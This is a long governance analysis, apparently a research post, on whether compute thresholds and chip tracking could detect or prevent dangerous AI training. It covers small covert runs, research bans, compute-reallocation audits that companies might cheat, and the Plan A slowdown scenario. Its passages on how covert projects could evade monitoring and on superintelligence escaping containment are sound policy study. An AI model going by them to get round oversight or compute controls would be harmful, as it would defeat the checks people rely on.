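Whether to raise or lower the thresholds is more disputed. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to regulate only the few most advanced models, since their training compute has grown. But a threshold meant to cover a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the EU would have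 to lower its threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in about two years. If it improves 16-fold a year, the EU would have to do so in ten months.

The guidelines follow the first purpose. They define high-impact abilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the time, and state that this level is not fixed. As the best models improve, an ability that qualifies as high-impact in 2026 may stop qualifying, even though more people will be able to afford the training that produces it.

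## What could be observed before, during and after a small run

A threshold helps only if somebody can find out that a run is happening. A project with 300 H100s would need about three months to perform 10^24 FLOP, and in that time it would look much like any other small user of AI chips. The authorities may have a better chance of detecting the project before the run, when researchers have to find the algorithm, or afterwards, when someone has to put the system to use.

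### Finding the algorithm

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it takes to invent a better way of training. (Peter Barnett is a co-author of the MIRI agreement, and a different person from Matthew Barnett, who made the argument from the brain.) The study covers 36 improvements to pre-training that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. For each one, Peter Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. Here are six of them:

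| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Divides text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | The basic network design | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW | A rule for adjusting parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals in the network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
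| ZeRO | Spreads a large model over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

The experiments behind the Transformer, the most important of these innovations, used a 25,000th of a human lifetime's compute. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used hardly any operations. Many of the nine were faster ways to get a mathematically identical result, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them, although testing them properly could take many chips for a short time.

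Peter Barnett then found that a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. These figures probably overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments or run them for longer. The MIRI agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s without registering them, so at least half of these innovations could have been developed on hardware that inspectors would not visit.

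However, the totals cover only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier work that each idea built on, and the later tests that showed it worked in large models. Leaving out the later tests can matter a great deal. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory that researchers tested mainly on small models in 2019. Its benefits became clear only as models grew. The study also excludes reinforcement learning and everything that companies have kept secret.

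Research is also using more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware grew 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s. Testing one new idea would then use as much compute as the brain does in a lifetime, and a cap at that level might slow progress. Peter Barnett concludes that, for now, caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as laws on research.

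### Research compute as a signal

Frontier companies do research on a far larger scale. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Half of the bill would rent the compute for more than 2,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP. In all of 2023, the company spent $433 million on compute (You).

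If progress depends on spending like this, an authority could track dangerous research by tracking spending and chips. People disagree about what the evidence from inside Anthropic implies for this. Evaluators from METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. The evaluators tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

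Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is only part of what a developer uses. Researchers who get more done with AI have more ideas to test, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by another factor of 1.37, making it twice as fast overall. On this model, AI accounts for 55% of this speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to compute. The split assumes that a company can keep adding compute at the same price. If extra chips become steadily more expensive, AI's share is larger. Tadepalli concludes that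 the result supports rules that limit research compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a different lesson. More research labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back, though a shortage could still appear later. The two readings can be reconciled, since there may have been no shortage because Anthropic could buy more chips.

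A small project couldn't do the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that developers with little compute find it harder to run experiments, and that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Research compute is therefore a useful sign of who can keep improving today's language models, but a much poorer sign of who might discover a brain-like learning rule. If the crucial experiments were as small as those behind the Transformer, they would fit on a single chip, and at a large company they would be hard to pick out from thousands of others.

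### Following the chips during the run

Once training begins, the project has to own or rent hardware. Scher and colleagues would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, inspections and the work of intelligence agencies. Some of these work on a small cluster and some don't:

| Instrument | 300 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Useful for new chips, if sellers must report buyers | Useful |
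| Cloud customer checks | Identify the customer, but the order is unremarkable | Identify one of very few such customers |
| Registration and inspection | Depends on owners registering or someone finding them | Useful, because the site is hard to miss |
| Power use | 420 kW, the same as about 330 homes | 140 MW, the same as about 110,000 homes |

Sales records track individual chips, so they are useful even when the chips aren't in a large data centre. A few companies make nearly all AI chips, and an order for 300 H100s costs $7.5 million to $10.5 million. Chips that people already own are harder to track. In late 2025, the world had the equivalent of 53,000 times as many H100s as the 300 in such an order. Monitoring only the well-known developers would miss many of these chips, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably isn't used for frontier AI.

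The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't shrink as the total grows. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that governments can't ignore old chips and wait for new ones to outnumber them. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of keeping some chips unregistered.

A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Renting 300 H100s for three months costs about $2 million, which is enough for a provider to notice if the law requires it to look for such orders. But the provider usually has no reason to know what a customer is computing, and many universities and start-ups place orders of this size, so customer checks are most useful when an authority already knows whom it is looking for.

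Power use is the weakest evidence of a small run, because a site that draws 420 kilowatts could be a factory or an office building. A site with 100,000 chips draws so much power that the grid operator must plan for it, but a brain-efficient run would never need that many chips.

Inspectors who find a cluster still have to determine whether its owner is training a new model or only running an existing one. Under the MIRI agreement, they would initially need continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips could eventually do some of this work. Peter Barnett mentions chips that count their own operations and enforce an allowance, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 83 years. The allowance would work as well on 16 chips as on 100,000, but only on chips that have the mechanism. Scher and colleagues also consider remote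 checks unreliable when nobody knows where the chips are.

Long runs are more likely to be discovered than short ones. Suppose the authorities have a 5% chance each month of discovering a project, through an inspection, an informant or luck. They would discover a three-month run 14% of the time and a five-year run 95% of the time. The monthly chance is probably lower for the smaller cluster that makes a run last five years, which would narrow the difference. Still, a limit on cluster size helps even if a patient group could complete a run within it, because investigators have years instead of weeks to find the project.

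### After the run

A finished system is easier to notice if its owners use it widely. A thousand H100s could run about 400 copies at human speed, so a group that wanted millions of copies would need a large data centre even if the training run was small. Selling access would expose the system to customers, competitors and regulators. If an unknown company with a few hundred chips released a model as good as the best from Anthropic or OpenAI, others in the field would want to know how it was made.

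None of this helps much with a group that keeps its system private and runs a few dozen copies. The authorities might learn of it only from an incident. Developers covered by the Californian and New York laws must report serious incidents, but a covert project presumably wouldn't report its own. Victims of a cyberattack can report it, but they wouldn't know from the attack which model was used or who trained it.

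Published research is another possible sign. A paper describing a method that learns from about as many words as a child hears, using modest compute, would alert governments, but it would also show every other reader how to do it.

People who know about a project may be the best source of information, because what they know doesn't depend on how many chips the project uses. Byrnes's guess of 30 person-years to perfect a brain-like algorithm amounts to ten people working for three years. Any of them could report the project to the authorities, but ten people are much easier to keep quiet than the staff of a large company.

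By this stage, the system already exists. It might fit into 10 to 100 GB, based on Byrnes's estimates of human knowledge, and somebody could have copied it before the authorities arrived. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop dangerous training before it starts. If merely running a model can cause catastrophic harm, governments must also control how people use chips, which requires more invasive measures than controlling training.

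### Company records, tests and loss

Several proposals avoid counting the operations in a training run. The simplest places duties on a company instead of a model, as New York's revenue test does. A company can't escape these duties by finding a more efficient algorithm, but a revenue test misses groups that have no revenue.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that during one week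 that month, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and research led by AI used about 12%.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how outsiders could check such figures:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the time, the type of chip, and the code or model involved.
2. It converts the totals to a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they improve the abilities of its models.
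3. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects that it counted as harmless.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, a company that uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable would cut this share to 20% under an agreement to slow down. They think the basic version of the scheme is too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

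An error of 6% is very large for someone looking for a brain-efficient run, though it is small for someone who wants to slow a whole company down. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP every 12 hours using 6% of them. A thousand of them, only 0.1% of the total, could finish a run of that size in a month.

Defining which research improves capabilities raises the same problem. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't easily get around, and would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. But they treat activities that take little computation as negligible. This is sensible for language models, whose progress seems to need large experiments, but it would fail for a method whose most dangerous experiments took little computation.

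Other triggers depend on what a developer's models can do, or on how fast they improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one such trigger in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. It applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the extra speed is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

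It is unclear whether Anthropic has reached that point. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the condition, while Cotra, who saw only the public version of METR's report, thinks it already has. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the tests, so the trigger of 2 is well within the range. The estimate drops to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included, as Lorica notes. Tadepalli's argument also affects the second half of the condition, because it gives compute credit that would otherwise go to AI.

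An earlier warning threshold led to a similar disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The tests may become less useful over time, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

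OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that doesn't depend on such tests. As Kaplan explains, companies would set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and the trend in a general index of ability, but thinks that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A brain-like system might not predict text, and would then have no comparable loss.

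All these signals are available only if the authorities already know about the developer. Somebody must hand over the logs, let testers use the model, or measure its loss and publish the result. A pace-based trigger also needs a record of past progress, which a new project doesn't have. Even a company that invites evaluators in may limit what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

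### Restricting the research itself

If a small run is hard to see and the system is hard to contain afterwards, governments could try to stop anyone from finding the algorithm. Scher and colleagues propose this, though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that limiting only the size of training runs would let AI keep improving through better methods. Gradual progress gives some warning, but a single discovery may not. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

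The ban would cover research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research on narrow uses could continue. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence rather than by monitoring chips. An unfamiliar method in an approved training run would also give inspectors evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think such checks are practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They cite existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

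Those precedents are only partly reassuring. A nuclear weapon requires special materials as well as knowledge, and inspectors can look for the materials. Peter Barnett's findings suggest that much AI research needs only a few chips, so a research ban would depend heavily on watching people.

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a lasting ban would have to stop progress in both chips and algorithms. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, continued progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Algorithms would be even harder to control if, as Barnett believes, most improvements come from small experiments and freely shared ideas. Stopping them would require global monitoring and police powers over what people ordinarily consider free speech.

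Countries would also have strong reasons to break an AI ban. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although most would benefit from doing so, and a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. Matthew Barnett concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, though he admits this is uncertain. His essay uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones that officials monitor for signs of forbidden work. The habits such a regime created could persist after it ended, as political differences between eastern and western Germany outlasted the Berlin Wall.

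The brain makes this objection more serious, because it is a reason to think that the compute needed could fall a long way. But the objection is about a ban that lasts for decades, and the essay explicitly sets brief pauses aside. How much surveillance a ban needs depends on how small a cluster could train a dangerous system, and that changes with time. Suppose such a system now takes 10^26 FLOP, or 7,900 H100s working for a year. The table shows how long it would take for smaller clusters to become sufficient:

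| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Until 1,000 H100s are enough | Until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.1 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 1.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 16-fold | 9 months | 2.2 years |

If the compute needed for this training fell no more than threefold a year, a government that only had to prevent it for two years could concentrate on large clusters. Restrictions that slowed research to the rate in the first row would extend that period to five years without monitoring home computers. Unlike a permanent ban, these restrictions wouldn't have to stop every researcher. Persuading large companies and well-known laboratories to stop publishing certain work might make a noticeable difference, because they do much of the most expensive research.

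The reply assumes that progress is gradual. If someone discovered a brain-efficient algorithm next month, 79 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and the table would be irrelevant. A temporary regime lowers the chance of such a discovery while it lasts, but can't rule it out.

Temporary measures also tend to become permanent. Matthew Barnett cites Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which was supposed to last three months and became part of a plan to close every plant. An AI pause might be especially hard to end if officials demanded proof that new systems were safe, since nobody knows how to provide it. Other pauses have ended, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists soon lifted. A pause with a fixed end date would lapse unless legislators chose to extend it.

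This reply is not enough to defend the MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, and they want governments to prepare for one that could last decades. They accept that officials could abuse the powers the agreement creates, and suggest narrow legal authority, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. They mainly argue that the alternative could be worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. That comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon. Matthew Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe could be worse than a police state if it were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence was strong enough to justify creating such a state.

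## Whether large developers would get there first

The main reply to the argument from the brain's efficiency is that large developers would meet each new danger before small groups did. If a new algorithm lets a group with a thousand chips train a dangerous AI, a company with a million chips can use it to train the same AI sooner, or a more capable one. The authorities already know who the large developers are, so the world would have some warning before the danger spread, even if no one could detect small training runs.

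### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the reasoning with a simple model. Let f(i, t) be the performance that a developer gets by spending i dollars on training compute in year t. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so at every level of spending

f(i, t + 1) > f(i, t)

As hardware and algorithms improve, the price of a given performance falls, which is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. A developer who spends the same amount every year also gets a better model each time, which is called the performance effect.

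Suppose a large developer, a smaller company and a hobbyist all want a model with some new ability, and at first none can afford to train it. After one round of improvements, the large developer can. The company can after two rounds and the hobbyist after three, but by then the large developer has moved on to models with abilities that neither can afford to train. In practice the gap may grow even faster, because the largest developers increase their spending more quickly than anyone else and no longer publish their best methods.

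Large developers' lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves accuracy much. Large developers can also give up their lead by publishing a model's parameters, or lose it if someone steals them. Training a specialised scientific model may not require a large developer. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train.

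Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Developers and governments can use that time to test models, share what they learn and build defences. That time may be short, since the summary of an interview with Heim, *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, suggests that within a decade or two a home computer might be able to train models that once needed a specialised supercomputer.

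The model also assumes that extra compute keeps improving performance. That is well established for language models, but nobody can test it on a brain-like algorithm until one exists. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a human brain ten times larger, once it had adapted to its size, would gain about four standard deviations of IQ, which would take an average person to about 160. If he is right, a large developer could use a brain-like algorithm to train a system well beyond human level while a small group was still training its first human-level one.

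### Whether a lead protects anyone

Byrnes finds this reply unconvincing in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. An AI that can arrange the release of a new pandemic is just as able to do so when better AIs exist elsewhere. The better AIs help only if their owners use them to make the world harder to attack, and Byrnes thinks there is a good chance the owners won't.

His example is gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Many clever people and powerful institutions could work to ban it, but most aren't trying, some have tried and failed, and a few are making the problem worse. The owners of the best AIs might likewise fail to coordinate, find that attack is inherently easier than defence, or have other priorities.

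Pilz and colleagues accept much of this. They expect leading developers to do best in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find software flaws before a weaker one exploits them. Even when the models are equally good, a large developer can run more copies. Biology is less promising, since even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model designed. Some defences would also need access to private messages or sensitive networks. And if the most advanced models are hard to control, nobody can safely use them for defence. A responsible developer might then decide not to deploy such a model, but the cost of training one would keep falling for everyone else.

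Yudkowsky does not find the record so far encouraging. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he asks where to find the AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it in advance. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that defensive technology should mostly "armor the sheep" and not "hunt down all the wolves". Repairing software flaws is a defence of the first kind. It works no matter who trained the attacking AI or how many chips they used, so it is especially useful against an undiscovered project.

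Byrnes doubts that this would be enough against a superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* discusses Paul Christiano's idea that safe AIs could use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need, for example by securing computers that it might otherwise hack. Byrnes replies that what counts as an opportunity depends on ability, so a far more capable system would find openings that human-level AIs had missed, even if people had used those AIs everywhere for five years. His objection is stronger if AI improves in a few large jumps than if it improves in many small steps, because with small steps each generation has to defend only against one slightly better than itself.

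### Whether the discovery would come from a large developer

Byrnes also questions whether large developers would be first. Researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a start-up or a university group might well find the new algorithm. It might then try to reach human level on the hardware it already had, because adapting the algorithm to run on many thousands of chips and explaining it well enough to attract investors could take longer.

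*Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario with almost no warning. Byrnes expects the new method to still look like an obscure research topic two years, or much less, before superintelligence. Its developers won't need income from customers to pay for chips, and their engineers will do better to work on the next version than to prepare the current one for release, so the world may never see an early version in use. He expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/200 of the central estimate for a human lifetime, so the scenario requires an algorithm far more efficient than the argument from the brain assumes.

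Greenblatt expects a slower and more visible transition, in which researchers find a worse version of the algorithm before the complete one. That version might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute to match top experts, which is 10^27 FLOP on the central estimate. Training would take 79 years on a thousand H100s and 29 days on a million, so only a large developer could do it. If the compute needed then fell threefold a year, small projects would catch up in 6.3 years. If it fell 16-fold a year, they would catch up in 2.5 years. Greenblatt thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster will have trained a system that automates much of AI research.

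He also expects developers to combine an early version with language models, or to train it to imitate large amounts of human work. Either could make a half-finished method useful sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would do more harm than good. A person who hears a puzzling remark may ask what it means, whereas a language model learns to say the same thing in the same situation. A reflex to repeat what others say would probably slow a person's learning. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that an AI could learn from far more examples than any person does.

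Games offer some evidence about how quickly AI could surpass human ability. Byrnes compares the new method with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and needed little further research to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. Greenblatt points out that it still needed more compute, and estimates that going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much. If the same held for general ability, a project that reached skilled human level with a thousand H100s in a month would need 30,000 to 300,000 to reach a strongly superhuman level in another month. That would be much harder to hide, although the human-level system could already be dangerous.

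Another commenter supports Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, or at least does little harm, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they first appeared. Researchers who had found only some of the parts should therefore already have something that works. The objection is that researchers may not find the parts in the same order. Inventors improved the steam engine step by step, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Byrnes adds that partial versions may work, but that language models can already do anything those versions will do, better and more cheaply.

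The two sides differ most over what an inefficient early version of a brain-like algorithm could do. A company will use 10^27 FLOP to train an unfamiliar algorithm only if it sees a reason to in small tests. Developers had such a reason with language models, whose predictions improved steadily with size. If a brain-like algorithm improves in the same way, large developers will probably notice it and scale it up first. If it does nothing impressive until it is nearly complete, they may ignore it.

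Greenblatt treats the investment boom as evidence for his side. People who expected a small group to suddenly build superintelligence had no reason to predict huge spending on AI beforehand, while people who expected gradual progress did. He thinks this should double the odds of the gradual view relative to the sudden one. Doubling seems reasonable, because the money went into language models and is weak evidence about how a different method would develop.

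He gives a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He would raise that slightly out of respect for people who disagree. He also gives about a 10% chance that a discovery will produce a sudden jump of at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

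Greenblatt's 3% estimate doesn't cover most of the cases that matter for the argument from the brain. A covert project might still do great harm if it had a thousand chips, took a year, or came second. The estimate also assumes that large developers aren't deliberately holding back for a long time, for example because of regulation. A treaty like MIRI's would make them hold back, and the restrictions that stopped them from building a dangerous system would also stop them from discovering the danger first.

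### Plan A

The AI Futures Project tried to design a slowdown that keeps the visible developers ahead. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describe the aim as "roughly a decade of slower, transparent development", which would give researchers time to learn how to control such systems.

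The plan depends on knowing where the chips are. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would let chipmakers sell only to licensed customers, and would find existing chips by inspecting large data centres and tracing sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

Under the plan, AI companies would have to publish their research so that outsiders could judge the risks. backslashN explains that publication is safe as long as the authorities monitor every cluster large enough to use the results. The plan also slows the search for better algorithms while allowing the supply of chips to grow, because knowledge of an algorithm can spread to a covert project, while a new data centre in Texas would not help one. The visible developers can therefore keep improving their models without helping a covert project much.

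The group assumed that China might start diverting chips a year before the deal. It gave an 80% chance that a well-run effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting clear evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so these shares would come to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The group's median estimate was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later, and one branch of the scenario uses 500,000. At 40% of peak speed, clusters of these sizes could finish training runs very quickly:

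| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 46 hours |
| 2.8 million | 15 minutes | 25 hours |

These times assume that the work divides perfectly, which it wouldn't in such short runs. Even so, the plan can't stop a covert project of this kind from matching the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. In a year, 1.5 million H100s could do that much computation about 19,000 times. The plan relies on the project not having an algorithm that can turn so little computation into a dangerous system.

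The paper gives a reason to expect that large developers would get there first, which is that progress in AI needs a lot of compute for experiments. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would have one two-hundredth as much for research, so it would fall behind unless it could obtain the methods others had found.

Critics of the plan think this neglects the possibility that a small laboratory finds a fundamentally better way to learn. One reader noticed the omission but largely agreed with it, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another considers it the plan's main weakness. In this critic's view, restrictions on data centres won't stop researchers from discovering an algorithm that runs on modest hardware, and the custom of publishing research would then make it available to everyone.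 The critic wants governments to punish the spread of dangerous methods and to allow only researchers with security clearances to work on them, as they do with nuclear weapons.

Kokotajlo is open to stricter rules if governments have the will to adopt them, but worries that the rules would leave the public less able to judge the risks of AI. Keeping a very efficient algorithm secret would also do little to stop the American or Chinese government from breaking the agreement, although it would stop small groups from using the algorithm. If only those two governments knew about it, each could run it in secret, and they are probably better placed than anyone else to hide large numbers of chips.

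The growing supply of chips is also a risk, because developers could quickly use them to build more capable AI if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder". The plan could instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. That would be easier to enforce, but hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total. A covert project with 100,000 chips matters much more when everyone else has a few hundred thousand than when they have 200 million.

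### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

The plan came out five months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had needed. In the thread that backslashN started in December, the commenter 2001zhaozhao concluded that frontier models take less compute to train than people had thought and that better training methods are easier to find. Both help a covert project, especially under a plan that requires developers to share their methods, so the pause can't last as long as planned.

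Nesov is less pessimistic, because the dangerous abilities may need more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that the model whose training Anthropic delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The covert projects in Plan A are so large that this distinction makes little difference for models of that size. With 500,000 H100s, a project could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 87 days. The difference matters for more demanding systems. Let D be the compute a dangerous system needs with the methods available when the pause begins. A covert project can train the system once better methods have cut that requirement to the largest run it can manage. A hundred days on 500,000 H100s comes to about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. If the project obtains every published improvement but no more chips, the pause could safely last this long:

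| Compute the system needs at the start (FLOP) | If the need falls 1.5-fold a year | If it falls 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 or less | No time | No time |
| 10^28 | 4.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 10^29 | 10 years | 3.7 years |

On these assumptions, a pause can last ten years only if a dangerous system takes about 10^29 FLOP and algorithmic progress slows greatly. If Anthropic's disclosure means that the true requirement is only a third of what people thought, the pause is 2.7 years shorter in the slower case and one year shorter in the faster case. The disclosure therefore supports 2001zhaozhao's conclusion to the extent that it lowers estimates of D, but Nesov is right that it doesn't determine D.

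### The length of the lead

The same arithmetic gives visible developers' lead if they didn't pause. With 200 times a covert project's compute and the same algorithms, they could train a given system 4.8 years earlier if the compute needed fell threefold a year, or 1.9 years earlier if it fell 16-fold a year. Either lead would be long enough to repair a lot of software, but it might not be long enough to develop and distribute vaccines for previously unseen diseases, or for governments to reach an agreement.

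A sudden discovery would remove nearly all of this lead. If someone published an algorithm that needed only 10^24 FLOP, the scenario's 100 million AI research chips could in theory finish the run in 25 seconds, and a covert project with 1.5 million chips could finish it in 28 minutes. A group with a thousand chips would need a month. The large developers could still train bigger systems and run many more copies, but they would have at most weeks to use that advantage to build defences against a small group.

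Governments can prepare some defences without waiting for large developers to reach dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon even if AI had made the knowledge widely available. These measures would work equally well however many chips the AI was trained on. They wouldn't stop an AI that could get around them, and they address only biological attacks.
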